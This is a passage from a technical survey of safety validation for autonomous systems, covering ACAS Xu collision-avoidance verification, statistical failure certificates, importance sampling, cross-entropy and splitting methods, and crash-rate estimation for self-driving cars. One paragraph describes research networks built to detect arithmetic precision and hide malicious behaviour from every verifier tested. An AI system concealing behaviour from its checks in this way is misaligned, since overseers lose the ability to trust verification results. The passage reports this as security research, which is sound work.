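The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so most methods enclose them in simpler shapes. This is safe because the shape contains every state that can occur, but it also adds states that cannot, and these errors accumulate. Suppose the intruder's possible positions relative to the ownship (the aircraft carrying ACAS Xu) fill a square. During a strong turn, the square rotates by 3 degrees per second as seen from the ownship. The smallest upright square around the rotated one is wider by a factor of cos 3° + sin 3°, or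 about 1.05. If the verifier draws a new upright square every second, the square is 4.4 times as wide after 30 seconds and 20 times as wide after a minute, although the true set has not grown.

A wider set is also more likely to include states with different advisories. The verifier then has to follow every resulting sequence of advisories, including those that no real encounter would produce. An overlap with the collision zone may therefore be a false alarm. Smaller starting sets reduce the error, but halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 times as many sets.

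*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used reachability analysis to prove the safety of VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified open-source example systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. The proofs hold only within stated limits on how the aircraft move.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the prototype safe across its full range of speeds and angles. They simplified the task by assuming perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. A real system must handle much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

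Bak and Tran also changed the system slightly, so that it rounds the state to a grid before running the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can run it on each one. They worked backwards from the collisions, which occupy a small area compared with the system's 10-nautical-mile range. For each set of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept the states in which the network would have given the required advisory. They repeated this until no such states remained, which proves that the collision set is unreachable, or until the aircraft were out of range, which reveals a path to a collision.

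The search usually found a path within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the first cases without rounding, the original networks also let the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the network's input for the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the actual direction barely changed.

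Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than an airliner normally cruises. The proof took 32 minutes. With the original networks, they found another collision at 964 feet per second.

The proof does not apply to the original networks, though a manufacturer could install the rounded system instead. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss one between checks. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in half a second. Bak and Tran note that a more conservative calculation could cover the time between checks.

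For comparison, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for encounters at the same altitude, and another 100 batches for encounters in which the aircraft were about to lose vertical separation. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 collisions each. The others averaged only 0.07, so about 93 per cent of them would contain no collision. In the collisions that did occur in these batches, the ownship flew no faster than 343 feet per second, so random testing did not come close to the case at 964 feet per second, which also involved aircraft about to lose vertical separation.

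*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a set of rules that earlier work had proved safe for an unlimited time, then checks whether a network for vertical advisories always obeys them. Only the proof about the rules involves the aircraft's motion, so the check on the network again concerns single decisions and doesn't need to follow the encounter step by step. The check also found unsafe advisories.

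### Exact arithmetic

Most verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers. The network on an aircraft uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because rounding drops the 1 in the first addition, while in double precision it equals 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 even in single precision.

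Rounding can cause errors in the verifier itself. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that their checks on rounding error did not guarantee correct results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited such errors to find inputs that violated properties that a verifier had reported as proved.

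Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic can miss errors, because the installed network still rounds its own calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. They designed these networks to be malicious, so the result does not show that the ACAS Xu networks have such a flaw. In an ordinary network, rounding is most likely to affect the decision where two scores are almost equal, and a proof that leaves a margin larger than the rounding error would still hold. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead examines tools that verify the code that implements the network.

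The 2026 competition changed its rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both results would be correct under the rules. A counterexample can now overrule another tool's proof only if it meets the constraints exactly when rerun with fixed software.

### Statistical certificates

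A proof that a policy always avoids collisions also has to assume limits on what the intruder can do, because a faster aircraft that deliberately chases the ownship can force a collision. The alternative is to accept that some trajectories fail and bound their total probability.

For a single decision, a verifier can do this without sampling. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on how often a network violates the second property in the table above. For three ACAS Xu networks, the bounds were less than 0.7 per cent apart after an hour. The calculation assumes that all inputs in the region are equally likely, which would not be true of real traffic.

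A statistical certificate applies to the whole closed loop. It states that the failure probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. The rule of three gives a certificate of this kind for ordinary sampling, but importance sampling needs a different formula because its failures have unequal weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for a set of starting conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe. They run a more accurate simulator from these starts and give each run a value of zero if it succeeds and its importance weight if it fails. With N independent runs, the bound is

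ε = Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Z̄ is the average of these values, V is their sample variance, and W is the largest weight possible. With a defensive mixture, W is 1/λ, where λ is again the share of runs from the nominal model. (The theorem as printed has the last term inside the square root, but the proof has it outside, as here.)

Dietrich and colleagues first tested the bound on a car braking behind another. The simplified model assumed the car could brake at 8 m/s², but the simulator allowed only 3 m/s². The true failure probability was about 0.845 per cent. With ten times as many runs, the new bound came nearly ten times closer to this value, while a binomial bound from ordinary sampling came only about three times closer.

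The second test used a quadcopter that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and β set to one in a million, the new bound was 1.38 per cent and the binomial bound was 1.43 per cent. The true value was about 1.37 per cent. The proposal had missed some of the failures, but the bound remained valid because most runs came from the nominal model.

These failures were not very rare, and the last term of the formula limits how useful the method is for rarer ones. At 95 per cent confidence, this term is about 8.6W/N, even if no run fails. With λ = 0.5, certifying a failure probability below one in a million would therefore take at least 17 million runs. By the rule of three, 3 million would be enough if none failed. Importance sampling can still give a much tighter bound when failures occur.

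A certificate treats the simulator as a black box, so it works for networks of any size, and for noisy sensors or slow pilots if the simulator includes them. Unlike a proof, it depends on how likely each encounter is. In Bak and Tran's simulations of aircraft about to lose vertical separation, about one run in 20 million ended in a collision. The policy could therefore meet a certificate's threshold of one in a million for these encounters, even though the collisions make a proof of safety impossible. If the dangerous speeds and angles were more common in real traffic than in those simulations, the certificate would no longer apply, but the collisions Bak and Tran found would still be possible.

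## Simulated driving agents: learning which scenarios to sample

In the small aircraft encounter, dynamic programming could calculate which starting positions were dangerous, and the proposal distribution used those results. A driving simulation is far too large for this, because its inputs include the position and speed of every nearby car and the habits of every driver. A crash may require an unusual combination of these inputs. The tester has to learn a proposal distribution from simulation runs, but direct sampling produces almost no failures to learn from.

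### The cross-entropy method

Near misses are much more common than failures, and they often resemble them. The simulator gives each run a safety score f, such as the shortest distance between two cars, and the run fails if its score is at or below a threshold γ. The cross-entropy method uses these scores to move the proposal towards the failures:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which is the nominal model in the first round.
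2. Keep the runs with the lowest scores, for example the worst 10 per cent.
3. Refit the proposal to the runs kept, counting each by its importance weight.
4. Repeat with the new proposal. The cut-off score falls from round to round until it reaches γ.

The tester chooses a family of distributions in advance, such as normal distributions with different means. If x stands for all the random inputs of a run and θ for the adjustable parameters, refitting means finding the θ that maximises

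Σ w(xᵢ) log q_θ(xᵢ)

over the runs kept. In the last round, this brings the proposal as close as the family allows to the optimal one, which is the nominal model restricted to failures. For a normal distribution, the new mean is the weighted average of the runs kept.

Suppose a car crashes whenever the driver ahead brakes at least 4 standard deviations harder than average, and nothing else matters. If braking is normally distributed, the crash probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The tester doesn't know the figure of 4 but can see how close each run came to a crash. With large batches and a normal proposal of fixed width, the search goes like this:

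| Round | Mean of the proposal | Braking in the runs kept | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | above 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | above 4 | 4.23 |

In the third round about a quarter of the runs crash, so the tester keeps exactly those. With the final proposal, 59 per cent of runs crash, and 1,000 runs give an estimate with a relative error of about 7 per cent. The three learning rounds of 1,000 runs each bring the total to 4,000. Direct sampling would need about 7 million runs for the same precision.

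### Two driving policies on Interstate 80

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to about 500 random inputs. They simulated a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with five other cars around the car being tested.

O'Kelly and colleagues built the traffic model from public recordings of drivers on that road. They trained one neural network to drive and a second to distinguish its driving from the recordings, rewarding the first whenever the second classified its driving as real. They trained several drivers this way and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the network's last layer, so each draw gives a slightly different driving style. They chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves.

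They tested one policy that drives mainly by lidar (laser range measurements) and another that also uses rendered camera images. The safety score was the shortest time to collision during the run, and a run counted as dangerous if this fell below a threshold. The results for the lidar policy, with standard errors, were:

| Method | Runs | Below 0.14 seconds | Below 0.19 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
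| Direct sampling | 1,300,000 | (1.2 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.33 ± 0.03) × 10⁻³ |
| Direct sampling | 100,000 | (2.0 ± 1.4) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.32 ± 0.12) × 10⁻³ |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | (2.0 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.08 ± 0.10) × 10⁻³ |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that the learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as direct sampling. Because the simulator also runs faster than real time, they estimate a total speed-up over road testing of 10 to 300 times per processor.

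These figures leave out the runs used to learn the proposal, which for the lidar policy took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If direct sampling had used all 600,000 runs, its standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, half that of the cross-entropy method. The camera policy results support the method better, because O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the lidar policy and needed only 20,000 runs for learning. At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, 50,000 further runs with the learned proposal gave an estimate of (5.9 ± 1.8) × 10⁻⁵, compared with (11.3 ± 4.6) × 10⁻⁵ from 50,000 direct runs.

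The cross-entropy estimates also tend to be low. At 0.19 seconds, the estimate for the lidar policy is 19 per cent below the one from 1.3 million direct runs, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera policy, the cross-entropy estimate is lower than the direct one at all four thresholds. The estimates at different thresholds share the same runs, so this could be due to chance, but a proposal that missed some kinds of dangerous scenario would produce the same pattern.

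The learned proposal made the other cars box in the car under test, and the cars behind it started about 20 per cent faster. It also caused many sideswipes. The search favoured them because O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the car's centre, which gives a sideswipe a lower value than a front or rear collision.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting also works through a series of falling thresholds, but it doesn't need a family of distributions. It writes the failure probability as a product. With levels L₁ > L₂ > … > Lₘ = γ,

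p = P(f ≤ L₁) · P(f ≤ L₂ | f ≤ L₁) · … · P(f ≤ Lₘ | f ≤ Lₘ₋₁)

A probability of one in a million can be split into six factors of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The tester draws 1,000 runs from the nominal model and sets L₁ so that the worst 100 fall below it. The tester then copies these 100 until there are 1,000 again and makes small random changes to each copy's inputs, rejecting any change that lifts the score above L₁ and accepting the others at a rate that depends on their nominal probability. After enough changes, the copies are close to a sample from the nominal model restricted to scores below L₁. The worst 100 of these set L₂, and so on.

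If the runs at each level are independent, each factor has a relative error of about 9.5 per cent. The squares of these errors add up, so the product of all six factors has a relative error of about 23 per cent. Direct sampling would need about 19 million runs to reach the same error. Splitting would need 51,000 if the tester made ten changes to every copy at each of the five later levels.

In practice the copies are not independent, because they all descend from the few runs that passed the early levels. If none of those runs was near a particular kind of failure, small changes to them may never produce it.

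Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard levels with a gradual penalty. The k-th distribution in their series is proportional to

ρₖ(x) = P(x) · exp(−βₖ · max(0, f(x) − γ))

At β₀ = 0, the distribution is the nominal model. As β increases, harmless runs become less likely the further they are from failing, while failing runs keep their full density. Because the penalty changes gradually, the sampler can use its slope to calculate which small change to the inputs would bring a run closer to failure.

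If Zₖ is the total of ρₖ over all inputs, then

p = (Z₁/Z₀) · (Z₂/Z₁) · … · (Zₘ/Zₘ₋₁) · (the share of failures in the last distribution)

Bridge sampling estimates each ratio from runs of both neighbouring distributions:

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = Eₖ₋₁[√(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁)] / Eₖ[√(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ)]

Here Eₖ is the average over runs from the k-th distribution. The estimate is accurate if the two distributions overlap well. To increase the overlap, Sinha and colleagues train a neural network that stretches and bends the input space so that each distribution resembles a standard normal.

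In theory, the computation needed to reach a given relative error grows with the square of log p. When p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, this method needs four times as much computation, while direct sampling needs a thousand times as much. This result assumes that the random changes thoroughly mix the runs at every step.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. The table shows their results converted to typical (root-mean-square) relative errors over ten trials. For the two racing policies, the errors include only variation between trials, because the true probabilities were uncertain.

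| Problem | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, policy 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
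| Car racing, policy 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

In the mountain car problem, a neural network controller drives an underpowered car up a hill. Earlier work had proved that the controller reaches the required score from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failures form a thin, curved region that random changes explore poorly, and splitting did worse there than direct sampling.

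The two racing policies steer from images and have almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but policy 1 is about 2.6 times as likely as policy 2 to end with a disastrously low score. Direct sampling and splitting both had errors of around 100 per cent, so neither could reliably distinguish the two policies.

### Learning from weaker agents

Without a graded score, these methods have no guidance until a run fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, address tests that report only whether a run failed. They learn from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often.

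During training, developers already record the starting conditions of each run, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. Uesato and colleagues train a neural network on these records to predict the failure probability c(x) from starting conditions x. To estimate the failure rate of the final agent, they draw starts from the nominal model and accept each with probability √c(x), which gives the lowest-variance proposal described for the aircraft encounter. Rejected starts take almost no compute because the simulator never runs them. To find a single failure as fast as possible, they draw 1,000 or 10,000 starts and run only the one with the highest predicted risk.

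They tested this on a racing car that must not hit the walls of a randomly generated track, and on a simulated humanoid that must not fall over.

| Simulated runs needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, direct sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, direct sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

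The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two give the number of runs needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of 3, with 95 per cent confidence. For the humanoid, finding a failure took an average of 77 hours by direct sampling and 6 minutes with the predictor, which took another 70 minutes to train.

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 runs. If a tester ran another 300,000 by direct sampling, the median agent would still have a 6.5 per cent chance of never failing. The most reliable of the five agents, which fails once in 180,000 runs, would have a 19 per cent chance. Most evaluations are much shorter than training. In 10,000 runs, the median agent would have a 91 per cent chance of never failing.

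The predictor also helps to choose between versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. After 500,000 direct runs in total, 36 versions had never failed, so direct sampling could not rank them. Using the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by direct sampling. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so the latest version was not the best.

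This approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar situations. If the predictor overestimates every risk by the same factor, the ranking of starts and the proposal stay the same, so it doesn't have to predict the final agent's failure rate accurately. But if late training replaces the old failures with a new kind, the predictor will favour the wrong starts.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starts from which the agent had failed during training. This took about 10,000 runs to find a failure in the median humanoid agent. But one of the five agents no longer failed from any of those starts, though it still failed from others. The predictor worked for all five because it had learned what dangerous starts have in common.

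Uesato and colleagues could check the accuracy of their risk estimates only because they also ran 5 million direct simulations of the car and 20 million of the humanoid. For testers who can't run such a check, they suggest splitting the runs between direct sampling and the learned method, and using the direct estimate if direct sampling finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as direct sampling alone.

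### When the proposal misses a failure region

Suppose a driving policy has two kinds of failure, A and B, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The true failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴. A learned proposal produces an A failure in half of all runs but a B failure in only one run in 100 million. If the weights are equal within each kind, they are:

- A: 10⁻⁴ / 0.5 = 0.0002
- B: 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁸ = 10,000

In 10,000 runs, the tester sees about 5,000 A failures and almost certainly no B failures. The estimate is 5,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁴, which is half the true risk, but its apparent relative error is 1 per cent.

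About one such experiment in 10,000 contains a single B failure, which adds 10,000/10,000 = 1 to the estimate. This makes the estimated failure probability about 1, which is 5,000 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because these rare results add exactly the missing 10⁻⁴ to the average over all possible experiments. But 9,999 testers out of 10,000 would report half the true failure probability with a tiny error bar.

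The usual checks don't reveal the problem. The 5,000 failures all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is the full 5,000. The weights of all runs should average 1, but missing B lowers this average by only 0.0001, while chance alone moves it by about 0.01.

A defensive mixture gives limited protection. If a tenth of the 10,000 runs come from the nominal model, the chance of seeing no B failure is still 90 per cent. When one does appear, its weight is about 10, and it raises the estimate from 10⁻⁴ to about 11 × 10⁻⁴ with a very wide error bar, so the tester can at least see that something is wrong. Reducing the chance of missing B to 5 per cent takes about 300,000 runs, because the rule of three requires 3/10⁻⁴ = 30,000 runs from the nominal model, and only a tenth of the runs come from it.

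The cross-entropy method can easily produce such a proposal. If A and B lie in opposite directions from typical traffic, a single normal distribution that moves towards A moves away from B. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen when the input is standard normal, failures occur above γ or below −kγ, and the proposal is centred on γ. For γ = 4 and k = 0.9, the missed region is five times as likely as the one found, so the tester would report about a sixth of the true risk. The proposal would reach the missed region about once in 70 trillion runs.

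In another test, on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal consistently gave about half the true failure probability, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5 per cent. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low. A mixture of two normal distributions gave good results, but in a real problem the tester doesn't know how many failure regions there are.

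### Searching more widely

One remedy is to spread the early samples more widely. A heavy-tailed distribution produces values far from its centre much more often than a normal distribution does. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, start with a heavy-tailed proposal and gradually switch to a light-tailed one as the search approaches the failures. They also start with 20 mixture components, and the algorithm deletes the unnecessary ones.

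Gao and Karniadakis ran each method 50 times on a problem with three failure regions, one of them easy to overlook. At the rarest setting, the older version of the method was wrong by 24 per cent on average with three components and by 31 per cent with six. The new method was wrong by 8 per cent. Its results varied by 15 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the older version with three components, so a tester who looked only at the spread would have chosen the less accurate method. They used mathematical and engineering test problems, not driving. Their final sample comes almost entirely from the light-tailed part, so a region missed during the search would probably stay missed.

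The tester can also deliberately search regions with little data. Moss and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts both whether an untested input will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. Running this surrogate takes much less computation than running the simulator. Each round adds three tests: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region.

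One experiment compared the three kinds of test on a problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 tests in total. Testing only the boundary gave an average error of 94 per cent, because it kept refining the edge of a region it had already found. Testing only uncertain inputs reduced the error to 4.4 per cent, and combining all three kinds reduced it to 3.6 per cent.

Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. After 999 simulated images, they estimated that it misses the runway in 0.58 per cent of cases. Direct sampling would have found only about six failures in that many images, giving a relative error of about 40 per cent. However, the test varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. Each additional input makes the input space much harder to cover, and the estimate depends on the surrogate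 being accurate between the tested points.

### An upper bound on the failure probability

Arief and colleagues try to guarantee that the estimate is not too low. They define an efficiency certificate as a proof that the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows no faster than a power of log(1/p). The certificate requires the proposal to cover every dominating point, which is the most likely failure in its own part of the failure region. Missing even one can cause the error described above.

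For a black-box policy, nobody can list these points with certainty, so Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on p instead. They assume orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scenario causes a failure, every more extreme scenario does too. Under this assumption, a safe run implies that all milder scenarios are also safe. For example, if the car is safe with braking of 3 and a speed difference of 2, it is safe with lower values of both. They count every scenario that no safe run has ruled out as a possible failure.

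The resulting region contains all the real failures, but its jagged edge has thousands of dominating points. A neural network fits a smoother boundary outside it, and an optimisation program then finds all the dominating points of the smoother region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) develops this approach further.

Arief and colleagues tested a car that follows a human driver for 60 seconds while the driver's acceleration changes at random every four seconds. In one setting, the smoother boundary had 42 dominating points and the jagged one had 5,644. A thousand runs were enough to calculate the bound to within about 1 per cent, but the bound itself may be further than that from the true probability. The simple cross-entropy method and splitting both gave lower estimates than methods that covered more of the failure region, so they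 probably missed part of it.

The assumption may well be false for a learned policy. A driving network could brake hard for a car that stops suddenly but fail to react to one that slows gently. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't apply in such cases.

### Diffusion models and a commercial truck

Diffusion models offer a more flexible family of proposals, which can follow failure regions of almost any shape. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains one to generate the disturbances that cause failures. As in the cross-entropy method, each round keeps the least safe runs and refits the model to them. The network also receives the safety score as an input, so it learns what distinguishes a near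 miss from a failure. Adding this input halved the number of rounds in a small test problem. On five problems with up to 1,200 random inputs, the model's samples matched the true distribution of failures better than those of the methods it was compared with.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the method and adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of its position.

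| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | about 95% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | about 3% (nine collisions) |

A simple driver model used for comparison collided in 40 per cent of direct runs, so the commercial planner is much harder to make fail. Adaptive stress testing found collisions with about a twentieth of the computation the diffusion model used, but nearly all were variations of one pattern. The diffusion model's collisions were more varied and much more likely under the nominal model. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

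The percentages for the last two methods are success rates of the search. Warner and colleagues report no reweighted estimate of the truck's collision probability. The direct runs give only an upper bound on that probability, 0.15 per cent by the rule of three, for this scenario and noise model.

Warner and colleagues also set the size of the errors in their noise model at the largest that a safety requirement would allow, rather than measuring a real sensor. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe. But their model draws a new, independent error at every time step. A real sensor with a small, constant bias could place the other vehicle too far to the left throughout the manoeuvre, which independent errors would almost never do. Such a sensor could meet the requirement and still cause more collisions than the simulation predicts.

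## Autoware at Mcity: crash rates from adversarial traffic

Road testing needs no traffic model, because the car meets real traffic. It does need a great many miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how many it would take to show that a self-driving car is no deadlier than human drivers in the United States, where 1.09 people die per 100 million miles. With each mile treated as one run, the calculation is the rule of three:

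(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05

The test would require about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

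Testing for more common outcomes takes far less driving. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot show before release that a car is safe in terms of deaths and injuries.

### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but those miles were probably not free of deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving a Waymo, none of them the Waymo's fault. In two, a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo. The third matches a case reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit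 by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), in which a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in August 2026.

The Dallas death happened after the period covered by the published mileage. If the other two crashes fall within that period, the upper 95 per cent bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the human death rate. Excluding those crashes because the Waymo was blameless would be unfair to human drivers, whose rate includes every death regardless of fault.

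The human rate is also an imperfect benchmark for a fleet. It includes each death once, while Waymo's record includes every crash involving one of its cars, and Waymo notes that the average reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. The human rate is national and covers freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

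Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its rates of less severe crashes with those of human drivers. The table shows Waymo's crashes alongside the number expected from human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
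| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed, head-on crash | 13 | 9 | not significant |
| Airbag deployed, secondary crash | 30 | 19 | not significant |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but its exact 95 per cent interval ends at about nine, still far below 58. For head-on crashes the interval runs from about 4 to 17, which includes the 13 expected from human drivers. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

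The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, estimates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The estimate is based on 64 Waymo crashes that the researchers judged serious enough to be reportable to the police.

Fleet mileage also pools many software versions, so it describes an average over past releases rather than one fixed policy. Waymo relies on a separate safety process to approve each new release. A developer without a fleet has no such record and has to estimate the crash rate in simulation or on a test track.

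### Hostile moves at chosen moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan use importance sampling to make simulated crashes more common. Their nominal model comes from recordings of human drivers. Every tenth of a second, it assigns a probability to each of 33 actions for every surrounding car: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side.

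The proposal distribution leaves nearly all of this traffic unchanged. A formula called the criticality measure estimates whether any car could cause a crash within about the next second. If one could, the formula identifies the most dangerous car and its most dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and a neural network sets the probability ε of that manoeuvre. The car's other actions share the remaining 1 − ε in their usual proportions, and all other cars drive normally.

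Suppose a driver would normally cut in at a certain moment with probability 0.0001, and the network raises this to 0.1. If the driver cuts in, the run's importance weight is multiplied by 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If not, it is multiplied by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. If a run has two such moments, and a driver cuts in only at the second and the run ends in a crash, it counts as about 0.0011 of a crash.

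At all other moments, the proposal equals the nominal model and the factor is exactly 1. The main advantage of this design is that only the critical moments, a fraction of a per cent of all time steps, can make the weights uneven. In the small aircraft encounter, a proposal that biased the disturbance every second produced very uneven weights after 40 seconds.

### Why dropping steps helps the training

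The network learns by reinforcement learning, which has its own problem with rare events. Training adjusts the network along an estimated gradient, the direction in which small changes to its weights would raise the expected reward. Each time step contributes

G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to action a in state s, and G is an estimate of the reward that follows. In a non-critical state, such as one with no other car nearby, the expected reward is the same whatever the action. The average contribution of that state is then

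G · Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = G · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual contributions are not zero, however, so these steps add noise to the gradient without adding any information. Dense reinforcement learning removes them and joins the remaining steps together.

Feng and colleagues prove that this leaves the average gradient unchanged and never increases its variance. If the noise is equally large in critical and non-critical states, the variance falls to at most its original value multiplied by the share of steps kept. They say this condition holds early in training, when the network's outputs are still random.

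The first test of the idea used a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight nearest cars and was rewarded for every crash it caused. Removing non-critical time steps discarded 99.3 per cent of the data, including every step of 80.5 per cent of runs, which should reduce the variance by a factor of about 140. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the task, while the dense version learned to cause crashes. In one crash, a car cut in front of the tested car and forced it to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into it. The 28 time steps between the two moves were all non-critical, so the dense version could connect the crash directly to the first move.

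The criticality measure is an approximation and may discard some steps that matter. Losing those steps would make training less effective but would not bias the crash rate estimate, because the importance weights use the probabilities the simulator actually applied.

### Why on-policy training gave too low a crash rate

To estimate a crash rate, the network should minimise the variance of the estimate, which is different from causing as many crashes as possible. With P for the nominal model, Q for the proposal and f equal to 1 for a crash, the part of the variance that depends on the proposal is

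Σ f(τ) P(τ)² / Q(τ)

If the training runs come from some other distribution B, this sum equals the average over those runs of

f(τ) · [P(τ)/Q(τ)] · [P(τ)/B(τ)]

The reward is the negative of this quantity. A run without a crash receives zero, and a run with a crash receives a penalty. The penalty is largest for crashes that the proposal makes too rare.

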